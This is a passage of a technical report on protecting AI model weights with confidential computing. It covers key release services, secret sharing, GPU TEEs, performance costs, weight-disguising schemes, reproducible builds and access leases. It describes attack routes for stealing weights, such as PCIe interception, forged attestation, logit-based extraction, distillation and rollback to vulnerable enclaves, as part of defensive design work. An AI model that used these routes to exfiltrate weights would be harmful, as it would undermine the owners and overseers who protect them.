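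Placing the service inside the model's own TEE comes closest to RAND's rule on keys for SL4 and SL5. Where the TEE lacks permanent storage, the service may have to keep the key in encrypted memory and never shut down. Much of the convenience of envelope encryption is also lost. If each TEE generates its own key, the owner can't encrypt the weights once and post the same file to everyone. The owner has to send the weights to each attested TEE over a secure connection, and the TEE then encrypts its own copy.

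A compromise is to run the key service in a separate TEE. The Confidential Containers project says that Trustee may run on a local server, with a trusted third party or in another TEE, and is developing official support for running it inside a confidential container. The owner would check that TEE's attestation evidence before loading the data key into it. Without a TEE, the key service should not run on the recipient's own cluster, because the cluster's administrators could read the secrets.

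### Splitting the authority to release

An owner can also prevent any single administrator from releasing the key. The simplest way is to require two people to sign every change to the policy. This stops a single dishonest employee, but the complete key is still stored in one service that an intruder could break into.

A stronger method splits the key itself. In Shamir's secret sharing, the owner encodes the key as the value where a line crosses the vertical axis and gives each party one other point on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and recover the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key.

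In a toy version, the key is 42 and the line rises by 17 at each step, so the three parties receive 59, 76 and 93. The parties with 59 and 93 can divide the difference of 34 by two steps to get 17, then subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. The real method does this arithmetic in a finite number system large enough for a 32-byte key. It can also require three or more shares by using a curve instead of a line.

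The model's owner, an outside auditor and a second office of the owner in another country might each hold a share of the key to the weights. Each would run its own key service, check the VM's quote independently and encrypt its share to the VM's public key. The VM could rebuild the key from any two shares, and the complete key would then exist only inside the TEE. An attacker who edited one service's policy would get only one share, which is not enough to rebuild the key.

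Splitting the key mainly protects against bribed administrators, stolen accounts and a break-in at one site. This protection depends on the parties being independent. Three services running the same version of Trustee would all have accepted the altered tokens of 2024. Splitting the key also doesn't protect against forged hardware evidence, because all the parties rely on the same chip maker's certificates. It makes the model less available too, since the model can't restart if two of the three parties are unreachable.

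### Keeping the service offline and recording its use

The VM needs the key service only when it loads the model. After that, the weights are in its protected memory, and it can answer prompts for weeks without contacting the service. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest keeping the service disconnected except when a VM has to decrypt the weights.

Suppose the key release service is connected only when a server needs a key. If the server restarts twice a month and each release takes ten minutes, the service would be reachable for 20 of the month's roughly 43,000 minutes. An attacker with a stolen password couldn't reach it the rest of the time, and a request at an unexpected time would be easy to notice. But after every crash, a person or some other trusted trigger would have to reconnect the service before the model could restart. This suits a few long-running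 servers better than a system that adds and removes machines every hour.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging each use of the key service to decrypt weights. A useful entry would contain the time, the attestation quote, the policy version and the decision. The owner could then compare key releases with known restarts and investigate any release that doesn't match one. The log should go to a system that the key service's administrators can't alter, since it is meant to detect misuse by them as well as by others. The log won't show whether someone extracts a key from a TEE after a legitimate release.

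### Release at a site with no outside network

Some recipients, such as government laboratories, won't connect the machine to any outside network. The encrypted weights can arrive on a disk, but verification normally uses outside services, which an isolated site can't reach. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, Trustee passes some evidence to vendors' online verifiers, such as NVIDIA's own service for GPUs.

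One solution is to carry the messages by hand. A courier brings a nonce from the owner, the VM produces a quote, and the courier takes the quote and the VM's public key back. The owner checks them using current revocation lists, encrypts the data key to the VM's public key, and sends the courier back with it. The courier doesn't need to be trustworthy, because only the VM can decrypt the data key. The VM has to keep running throughout, since its private key exists only in memory. If it restarts, the exchange has to begin again.

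The other solution is to put a verifier and a key service on the site, with local copies of the certificates, revocation lists and reference values. Restarts then take minutes instead of days, but the revocation lists are only as recent as the last delivery. The recipient also controls the building. If its staff can administer the key service, they can edit the service's policy and have the key released without the owner's consent.

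### Ciphertext stolen now and decrypted later

The encrypted file may travel by any route, so the owner should assume that somebody has copied it. A thief can keep the copy for years, hoping to decrypt it later, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Changing the keys afterwards doesn't protect that copy, because the old data key still decrypts it.

The main long-term concern is that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption used in the release. It could calculate the private key from the public key in RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the usual public-key methods. The release also uses AES-256, but the best known general quantum attack on it would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, far too many to carry out.

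So the thief would attack the release message rather than the 1 TB file's encryption. If the service encrypts the data key with RSA, a thief who recorded the reply and the VM's public key could one day use a quantum computer to recover the 32-byte key and decrypt the whole model. The recipient is in the best position to do this, because its host stores the encrypted weights and carries every message between the VM and the service. Erasing the temporary private key doesn't help, because the quantum computer could derive it from the public key.

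Trustee's message format has this exposure. docs.rs' *kbs-types 0.15.0*, the code library that defines the messages, allows only an RSA or elliptic-curve key as the VM's public key. Ortiz shows the broker's interface running over HTTPS, which adds a second layer of encryption, but the sample configuration from Confidential Containers uses an unencrypted `http` address.

Post-quantum key exchange replaces the vulnerable step with one that no known quantum algorithm can break efficiently. The main standard is ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. Designers often combine it with an elliptic-curve method in a "hybrid", so that an attacker has to break both. They can make the change in the TLS connection or in the encryption of the data key. Either would protect a recorded release, provided the TLS connection ends inside the VM.

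The sequence of messages stays the same with a post-quantum key. An ML-KEM public key in the common middle size is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for a popular elliptic-curve key, but the report data needs only a hash of it. Standards for putting such keys into attestation evidence are still being written. A June draft (IETF, 2026) defines a common way to state a VM's public key in its evidence and lists post-quantum and hybrid keys among its keywords.

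The signatures on quotes will need post-quantum replacements too, but chip makers have until a capable quantum computer exists to make the change, because forging a signature in 2040 would not decrypt a message recorded in 2026. Replacing the encryption of the data key is more urgent, because an upgrade protects only later releases. If a thief has already recorded an RSA-encrypted release along with the encrypted model file, the owner can only hope that the model loses its value before a quantum computer can decrypt it.

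## How are the weights protected on the GPU?

Once the loader has the data key, it decrypts the weights inside the confidential VM. The weights then have to move to GPUs, which a large model needs to run at a useful speed. The confidential VM's protection covers only the main processor and the memory that processor encrypts, but a GPU has its own processors, firmware and memory. A VM can protect data on a disk by encrypting it before sending it out, but that isn't enough for a GPU, which has to compute on unencrypted weights.

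The weights can also be intercepted on their way to the GPU. They travel over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, inside a machine the recipient controls. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a 2021 attack called Hermes, in which researchers reconstructed neural networks exactly from recorded PCIe traffic.

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* pairs a TEE on the main processor with a confidential GPU. NVIDIA introduced confidential GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published only an outline of the design, and most of the firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest of the design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

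### How a Hopper GPU identifies itself

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture and certifies the key through a chain that ends at its root certificate. When the GPU starts, each stage of firmware checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before running it. The GPU then derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and its firmware measurements, and certifies that key with the identity key.

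The GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurement records. To check it, a verifier follows the certificates back to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed list of acceptable measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with those in the report.

The weights' owner has less control over this check than over the VM check. The owner can rebuild the loader but not NVIDIA's closed firmware, so it has to accept NVIDIA's list.

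A genuine GPU report also doesn't show that the GPU is attached to the VM that requested the key. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that, like Trustee, ties the GPU's evidence to the processor's quote, so that one Intel signature covers both devices. An attacker who has the processor's attestation key can break this link. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers did this to pass off borrowed GPU evidence as their own.

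### How the weights reach GPU memory

The weights cross to the GPU in three steps.

1. **Session keys.** NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential VM, and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
2. **Staging.** Software in the VM encrypts a block of weights and places it in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can read.
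3. **Decryption.** A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the *compute protected region*. This region takes up most of the GPU's memory, and the host can't access it.

Each channel also keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the host can't replay an old block.

On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrator can read the device's memory and control registers over PCIe. Confidential mode blocks the protected memory and hides most of the registers. Gu and colleagues read every position in the H100's 16 MB register space with the mode off and then on. The share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 positions). NVIDIA hasn't published what those positions contain, so outsiders can't tell whether they reveal anything useful.

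Confidential mode also restricts tools that could reveal what the GPU is doing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU activity and that precise on-device timers become unreliable by design. They had to turn on a GPU debug mode to time individual commands. An owner should refuse to release weights to a GPU in debug mode, just as it would refuse a VM with a debug flag set.

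### Which parts are encrypted?

Encryption protects the weights on the way to the GPU but not in the GPU's memory.

| Location | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link | Data encrypted by software | Data encrypted by software |
| GPU memory | Readable, but closed to the host | Readable, but closed to the host |
| NVLink, the direct link between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

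Sources disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, and Asad and Grunseid describe it as encrypted. Gu and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the weights are in plaintext and protected by access controls. The plaintext account is better supported, because Gu and colleagues studied the security design, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security guarantees as given.

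The difference matters if someone can physically reach the memory chips, an attack that Gu and colleagues' threat model excludes. The memory is inside the same package as the GPU, and opening the package to probe the memory would probably destroy the chip. This makes an attack harder, but it doesn't meet RAND's SL4 requirement for protection against physical attack.

### What Blackwell and Rubin change

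Large models have to be split across several GPUs. Hopper's mode for this, called Protected PCIe, assigns a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted for speed. This keeps out other customers, but not a recipient who can attach equipment to the links in its own server.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic, although an observer may still learn something from the traffic's timing. Blackwell also lets a server divide its GPUs among several confidential VMs. Yin and Wang ran two such VMs at once on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Each VM had two GPUs and could see only those two.

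The host still configures the switches that connect the GPUs, using an NVIDIA program called Fabric Manager. The attestation evidence covers neither this program nor the routing tables it writes, so releasing weights to a multi-GPU server means accepting a component that the owner can't verify. A VM with a single GPU doesn't have this problem.

Another planned change, called trusted I/O, would remove the staging buffers. The VM would check the GPU's evidence and then let the GPU read the VM's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts everything that crosses PCIe. This would reduce transfer overhead and the risk that software leaves something unencrypted. It needs support from the main processor (Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO), the GPU and the operating system. Linux gained the first parts of this support in February 2026. Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and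 Blackwell still relied on staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

NVIDIA describes Rubin as its third generation of confidential computing. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack, forms a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", which lets an AI company run and verify a dedicated machine without a cloud provider's software underneath. This would address the complaint that providers put their own code back into the TCB. These are NVIDIA's own descriptions, and the independent studies discussed here tested only Hopper and Blackwell.

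### What an independent study found on Hopper

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University also examined whether data stays protected as it moves between the VM and the GPU. They assigned one H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server and added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and to the encryption library that NVIDIA's closed-source software uses.

They identified six routes that data takes. They didn't find any that exposed weights, but the host could see, and sometimes alter, information around the encrypted data:

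- **Commands to the GPU.** The contents are encrypted, but the headers and position markers of the queue are readable. A host could track activity, and by changing the markers it might reorder, repeat or drop commands.
- **Small memory transfers.** Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing can reveal size.
- **Memory erasure.** The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory but doesn't encrypt them. The signal that reports completion has no protection, so a host could tamper with it.

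Two other routes, for memory management and error reports, had weaknesses that the team considered less serious. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

The weights travel by the sixth route, which the researchers could say the least about because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for computing on GPUs. They saw CUDA fetch the right keys and call the encryption library, and they inferred the rest.

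Later performance tests supply some of the missing evidence that CUDA encrypts bulk data. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to a VM and observed the library decrypt 8.44 GiB, enough to account for the whole transfer. When Yin and Wang disabled the processor's encryption instructions, two-way transfers slowed from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. These results don't rule out that smaller amounts of data cross unencrypted.

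The study also covers only one GPU model with two driver versions, and the team couldn't inspect the GPU's firmware or test several GPUs together. It shows that the design broadly works as NVIDIA describes, but it isn't a full security audit.

### What the protection costs

Confidential mode can reduce a server's throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, depending largely on the software. The table compares throughput with the mode on and off. SGLang and vLLM are popular programs for serving language models.

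| Model | GPUs | Software | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | SGLang as shipped | 64 | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | SGLang with fixes | 1 to 32 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 B200 | SGLang with fixes | 32 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | SGLang with fixes | 32 | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
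| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 B300 | vLLM with default settings | 128 | 21.5% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 B300 | vLLM with one setting changed | 128 | 9.2% | Yin and Wang |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. The best results in the table support that figure, but an operator who runs standard software with default settings may get much less. Both research teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs.

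The calculations hardly slow down. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. But the speed of copying from the VM to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s for a single CUDA context (roughly, one program's session with the GPU). They saw a similar drop on an H200, a Hopper chip. Since the weights stay in GPU memory once loaded, the main slowdown comes from the smaller messages that the VM and GPU exchange as the model runs.

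Asad and Grunseid measured one such message, the command that starts a piece of work on the GPU. It took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, an increase of 12.25. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with a batch of eight, vLLM sent about 185 of these commands at each step of generating text:

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. This increase is fixed, so a larger batch spreads it over more tokens. Software can also record many commands in advance and submit them together, which reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

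Yin and Wang traced most of the loss in their tests to small copies instead. One type of copy took 32 microseconds normally and 1,389 in confidential mode. By default, vLLM tries to overlap copies with other work, but confidential mode makes the program wait for each copy to finish. Turning the overlap off recovered 57% of the lost throughput. Both teams attribute the slowdown to the exchange between VM and GPU, but they identify different operations, which may be because they used different GPUs, models and software.

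Splitting a model across GPUs adds the overhead of encrypting NVLink, which reduces bandwidth by about 10% when the GPUs combine their results. The slowdown depends on the workload. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers. Training, which requires far more communication between GPUs, ran 10 to 13% slower.

Slow copying also delays a server's restart after a key release. With vLLM's default loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, onto a confidential B300. A loader that copied through several contexts at once reduced this to 8.4 seconds.

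### Accelerators without a TEE

Many recipients have GPUs or other accelerators with no confidential mode. One option is to attach the accelerator to an enclave on the main processor, so that only the enclave can control it. Gu and colleagues describe several research designs of this kind, including HIX, which changes the connection between processor and GPU, and SAGE, which uses an Intel SGX enclave to check the code running on the GPU.

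These designs mainly protect against a hostile operating system. HIX, for example, doesn't protect against someone who taps the PCIe link or the GPU's memory. Such designs may suit a cloud whose physical security the weights' owner trusts, but they are a poor fit for a customer's own data centre.

Another option is to run the whole model inside the CPU's enclave, which gives up the GPU's speed. As a compromise, some systems keep only a few layers in the enclave, but the recipient can then read all the others.

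### Computing on disguised weights

In *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the TEE instead uses secret random numbers to disguise the weights and sends the disguised model to an ordinary GPU. The GPU computes on disguised inputs and returns a disguised answer, which only the TEE can convert back.

The method relies on the fact that most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies an input X by weights W. The TEE chooses secret matrices P, Q₀ and Q₁ and gives the GPU these two products:

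disguised input = P X Q₀

disguised weights = Q₀⁻¹ W Q₁

When the GPU multiplies them, Q₀ and its inverse Q₀⁻¹ cancel out:

(P X Q₀)(Q₀⁻¹ W Q₁) = P (XW) Q₁

The result is the correct product, XW, disguised by P and Q₁. The next layer's weights begin with Q₁⁻¹, which cancels Q₁, so the calculation can continue without returning to the TEE.

For example, suppose the input is (1, 2) and W = [4 1; 2 5], with each matrix written row by row. The true answer is (8, 11). With P = 3, Q₀ = [1 1; 0 1] and Q₁ = [2 0; 1 1], the GPU receives the input (3, 9) and the weights [0 −4; 9 5]. It returns (81, 33). The TEE divides this by 3 and multiplies the result by the inverse of Q₁ to recover (8, 11).

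Between these multiplications, a model applies functions to each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU would give the wrong result on numbers that a random matrix has mixed together, so Amulet first converts the mixture into a shuffled list in which each value is multiplied by random positive numbers. ReLU works correctly on this list, and Amulet then mixes the results again. Amulet has to disguise these steps because an attacker who saw a layer's real inputs and outputs could solve equations for its weights. For the same reason, unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs could put weights at risk even if it carries only intermediate results.

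Before disguising the input, the TEE subtracts a fresh random matrix from it, so a user can't learn about the weights by choosing special inputs. Each pass through the model needs only two exchanges with the TEE, one at the start and one at the end.

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an Intel SGX enclave and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super GPU. Models protected by Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as the same models unprotected on the GPU, but were 8 to 9 times faster than models run entirely inside the enclave. Accuracy didn't change. The disguised models ranged from 1.27 times the original size for one image-recognition model to about three times for another.

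The largest model tested was GPT-2-xl, a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion weights. The test task was classification, which takes one pass through the model, whereas a chatbot needs a pass for every token. Each pass needs new random masks, which took 0.72 seconds to prepare for GPT-2-small. The TEE can prepare masks while the device is idle, but a busy server running a model hundreds of times larger would have little idle time.

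Amulet's security depends on the TEE keeping the matrices secret. Mao and colleagues rely on other defences against side channels, and they don't try to stop someone from copying the model's behaviour by asking it many questions. Within those limits, they claim a mathematical proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights.

This claim seems too strong for a whole language model. The proofs treat layers separately, but Amulet's formulas for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, reuse the same secret matrices. Amulet disguises two of the weight matrices there as N⁻¹W₁S and S⁻¹W₂N. Multiplying them gives:

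(N⁻¹W₁S)(S⁻¹W₂N) = N⁻¹(W₁W₂)N

The result has the same eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) as the undisguised product W₁W₂. Someone with the disguised model therefore learns something about the weights, though far from enough to reconstruct them. Researchers have broken several earlier disguising schemes, so an owner of valuable weights should wait for independent attempts to break this one before relying on it.

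Some similar methods protect the user instead of the model's owner. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) presents Talaria, which disguises prompts before a cloud GPU processes them. Talaria leaves the weights readable on that GPU, so it wouldn't help an owner hide them from the GPU's operator.

### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM as extra protection for weights that remain readable in GPU memory. Serving software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks and in a predictable order, so a thief who copied the raw memory could work out where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles weights within and between layers and scatters them across physical memory. It also shapes PCIe traffic to slow copying. The serving software keeps a map of the layout, so the model still runs at close to normal speed.

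CloakLM doesn't encrypt the weights, so a thief with a complete copy of the memory would have every weight, though in the wrong order. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM also assumes that the operating system, drivers and serving software are trustworthy, since anyone who controls them could read the map. A recipient who administers an ordinary server could therefore defeat it easily. It would be more useful inside a confidential VM, where the host can't read the map and the remaining threat is someone who extracts the GPU's memory by physical means.

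## Can the approved software leak the weights, and can access be withdrawn?

Encryption and access controls prevent the host from reading the weights, but the loader inside the VM has to read them. The hardware gives the loader the same protection even if it has a flaw or a hidden function that copies the weights out. The owner therefore needs good reason to trust an image before approving its measurement, and a way to withdraw approval if a flaw is found later.

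### How the parties come to trust an image

Publishing the loader's source code, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, lets the model's owner, the service provider and the people who send prompts all audit it. If only the owner and the provider can read the code, the people who send prompts have to trust what those two say about it.

The machine runs a compiled binary, and whoever builds it can add code that even a careful audit of the source would miss. The recipient could add a function that writes the weights to disk, or the owner could add one that sends the recipient's prompts to the owner.

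In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the model provider builds the image. This suits the owner of the weights, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the model provider among the threats the design doesn't stop. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on signed files, permitted network paths and logging rules without reading all of each other's source code, though it says code that handles customers' data may need more.

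The roles are different in NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software control the guest system, its runtime policy and Trustee's configuration. A recipient that operates the platform would therefore supply some of the code meant to keep it from accessing the weights, so the owner should itself rebuild or inspect those parts.

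A reproducible build removes the need to trust the builder. One party publishes the binary, and the others rebuild it from the same source and compare the bytes. For the bytes to match, the compiler, the container builder and the tool that packages the image must behave the same way each time. An owner that builds its own loader also benefits, because a second build on a separate machine can expose malicious code that an intruder planted on the first.

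Few TEE projects publish enough for outsiders to reproduce their builds. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE deployments from a public list of SGX software and two cloud marketplaces. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a reference to compare a build with, or both. Most of the 88 had source but no reference. The team reproduced seven of the other 27 from public documentation and three more with the developers' help, but couldn't reproduce the remaining 91% of the 115.

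Most of the mismatches had mundane causes. One Microsoft framework matched only when the team built it in the same directory path that the original developers had used. Two other programs generated a new certificate during each build, so no two builds could match. For one TDX product, MRTD and one runtime register matched the published release, but the other three runtime registers didn't, and nobody could explain why. A policy that requires every register to match would reject that rebuilt image.

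The sample was mostly SGX software, with only three TDX deployments, so the 91% figure may not apply to model loaders. The choice of build tool mattered more than the chip. Among projects other than academic prototypes, three of the seven that used tools designed to hold every build input constant were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no particular build system. The work can take only weeks. One developer told Wilde and colleagues that an employee had spent five to six weeks on it.

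If the builds don't match, an auditor can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or the parties can adopt a binary that a third party has already checked. Another option is to build the program inside a TEE. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a tool that records the source version, dependencies, compiler and output hashes, then puts a hash of this record into the report data of an attestation report. A verifier can then check the signature and the hashes without repeating the build.

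This moves trust from the builder to the chip maker. Arko and Asad, whose company develops Kettle, exclude invasive physical attacks and say the evidence proves where a binary came from, "not software intent". An attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge both the build record and the quote from the machine that later runs the program. Rebuilding from source doesn't have this weakness.

Building inside a TEE also works when the source has to stay private. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the builder publishes a signed statement containing a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings and the measurement of the resulting image. An outsider learns that the source with that hash produced that measurement, without seeing the source or the binary. Someone still has to audit the source and check that it matches the published hash.

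### Logs of approved measurements

A public log lets outsiders see which images an owner has approved. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes the usual form, an append-only history built on a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash covers the whole log. In a log of about a million entries (2²⁰), 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is present. Altering an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept the old root can detect the change.

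The operator could still show one version of the log to the recipient and another to an auditor. To catch this, readers or independent witnesses have to compare the roots that readers have received. Some systems run the log inside a TEE instead.

The service that releases the keys to the weights should refuse any software whose measurement isn't in the log. Otherwise an administrator could approve a backdoored image without recording it. But even with this rule, people may not notice a bad approval in the log until after the weights have leaked. An owner could require each entry to be public for two days before it takes effect, though this would also delay emergency fixes.

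### How approved software can leak weights

Software built faithfully from source code with no deliberate backdoors can still contain bugs. The recipient is well placed to exploit bugs in any code that interprets input, because it controls much of what the loader reads, including prompts, files on the disk and replies that arrive over the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about bugs in the code that reads prompts and model files, and in small clients inside the VM, such as the one that looks up network addresses. The host can pose as the server such a client contacts and send it a malformed reply.

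The loader can check the authentication tag on each piece of the model file before interpreting the contents, which prevents the recipient from attacking the loader with an altered file. This check doesn't stop attacks through prompts, because the recipient is allowed to write those.

Even a small leak can expose the whole model, because the 32-byte data key decrypts all the weights. Heartbleed, a flaw found in widely used encryption software in 2014, exposed up to 64 kB of a server's memory per request. A loader should therefore erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, so that a thief would then have to extract the weights themselves.

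Loose network rules make it easier to leak the weights. On AWS's Nitro Enclaves, a file on the host lists the outside services that an enclave may contact. If nobody updates the list, it may include addresses that the current program no longer needs. Debug modes can also expose the weights, and the loader also has to confirm that the GPU's own debugging and monitoring features are off.

Dependencies are harder to control. An inference image can contain an operating-system kernel, a Python interpreter, PyTorch and many smaller libraries, and compromising any of them puts malicious code beside the weights. Build tools carry the same risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that a set of enclave build tools was downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them.

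The standard remedy is to keep the VM image small. NVIDIA limits it to the inference server, the attestation client, start-up code, GPU libraries, certificates and health checks, and disables remote login. But the inference server is itself a large program. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* places complete servers such as vLLM and Triton inside the confidential VM, so a serious bug in one of them is a bug in the TCB. Disabling remote login does little to protect against a flaw in the server's prompt-handling code.

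### Copying a model through its answers

Even a loader with no flaws has to return answers, which a recipient can use to copy some of what the model does. A TEE controls who can read its memory, but not what its output reveals. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) makes this point about users' private inputs, and it also applies to the model.

Some attacks recover actual weights from a model's outputs. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The lists of scores vary in only *h* independent directions, however large the vocabulary is. If *h* is 4,096, someone who collects 5,000 full lists will find that only about 4,096 are independent. That count reveals *h*, and the lists reveal the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates.

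Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024 with two small OpenAI models, for under $20. Providers have since restricted access to the scores, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The method also recovers only a small part of a large model. With *h* at 16,384 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the last layer has about 3.3 billion weights, or 0.3% of a trillion-weight model. An owner can block this method by approving only a loader that returns text and doesn't let users adjust the scores.

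Distillation is harder to prevent. It involves training another model on the first one's answers, which gives similar behaviour without the original weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Those figures are Anthropic's own and don't show how much of Claude's ability the other companies gained.

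A company that hosts its own model can look for suspicious patterns of use, but it loses most of that ability if it ships the model to a customer's building and promises that prompts stay private there. The loader could limit the number of answers, but the recipient could reset a counter held in memory by restarting the VM. The key release service would therefore have to keep the count and grant each new allowance.

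### Why a released key can't be recalled

The key release service cannot withdraw access from a VM that is already running, because attestation is "typically a one-time startup event", according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The owner can refuse the next key request, but the recipient decides when to restart the VM and trigger that request, and may never do so.

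NVIDIA's test plan has the same limit. One test in *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* checks that decryption fails at boot or start-up if the model provider disables a key. No test covers a VM already running with the weights in memory.

A lease would let the owner's permission expire. The owner approves only a loader that erases the weights unless the key release service renews permission within a set period, such as 24 hours. At each renewal, the VM sends a fresh quote, and the service checks it against the current policy. The service can then stop a VM with outdated software or firmware by refusing renewal, but it can't detect a break-in that happened after the VM booted.

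The loader also needs a clock that the host can't slow down or turn back. Without one, the loader could stop after a fixed number of answers, such as a million. This limits how much the recipient can use the model, but a VM that answers no prompts could hold the weights indefinitely while the recipient works on an attack.

Leases also make the model less reliable, because it stops if the key release service is down when a lease ends. The service has to be reachable every day, which largely defeats the plan of keeping it disconnected between restarts. An isolated site would need a daily courier or a local key service.

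### One flaw, with and without a lease

Suppose a recipient who wants to steal the weights runs version 3 of a loader, and a researcher publishes a flaw in the loader's prompt parser on Monday at 09:00. The ower takes six hours to remove version 3 from its policy. The recipient needs two days to turn the flaw into a working attack. The VM renews its lease every day at 14:00.

| Time | 24-hour lease | Permanent key |
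|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00: flaw published | VM is vulnerable | VM is vulnerable |
| Monday 14:00 | VM renews, since version 3 is still approved | VM has no need to contact the service |
| Monday 15:00: owner removes version 3 | No more renewals, but the VM still runs | No new releases, but the VM still runs |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Lease ends and the loader erases the weights | VM still runs |
| Tuesday 18:00 | Recipient starts version 4 and receives the key | VM still runs version 3 |
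| Wednesday 09:00: attack ready | No VM running version 3 has the weights | Recipient takes the weights |

The lease limits the exposure to 29 hours here. In general:

longest exposure = time to update the policy + length of the lease

In the example, this is 6 + 24 = 30 hours. A one-hour lease would reduce it to seven hours, six of them from the owner's delay. If the recipient had finished its attack by Monday evening, it would have taken the weights with either lease. A lease also doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

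Reproducible builds complicate urgent fixes. A developer interviewed by Wilde and colleagues noted that publishing the source of a fix shows attackers the flaw before users have installed the update. The owner of the weights can withdraw the old version before publishing the new source, but the recipient may then have no working model until it has checked and installed the update.

### Bringing back a retired enclave

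Suppose the owner approves version 4 but forgets to remove version 3. Six months later, the recipient starts its old copy of version 3. The quote is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the measurements are on the approved list, so the service releases the key. The recipient uses the published flaw in version 3 to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. A lease doesn't prevent it, because the service would renew the lease for version 3 just as it would for version 4.

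Owners may want to leave old versions approved in case an update fails. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises operators to "preserve rollback values" when they change the guest image. It doesn't say to keep these values in the active policy, and an owner protecting weights shouldn't do so if the old version has a known flaw. The owner can keep the values on file and approve them again if necessary. It should also try to start each retired image and confirm that the service refuses it.

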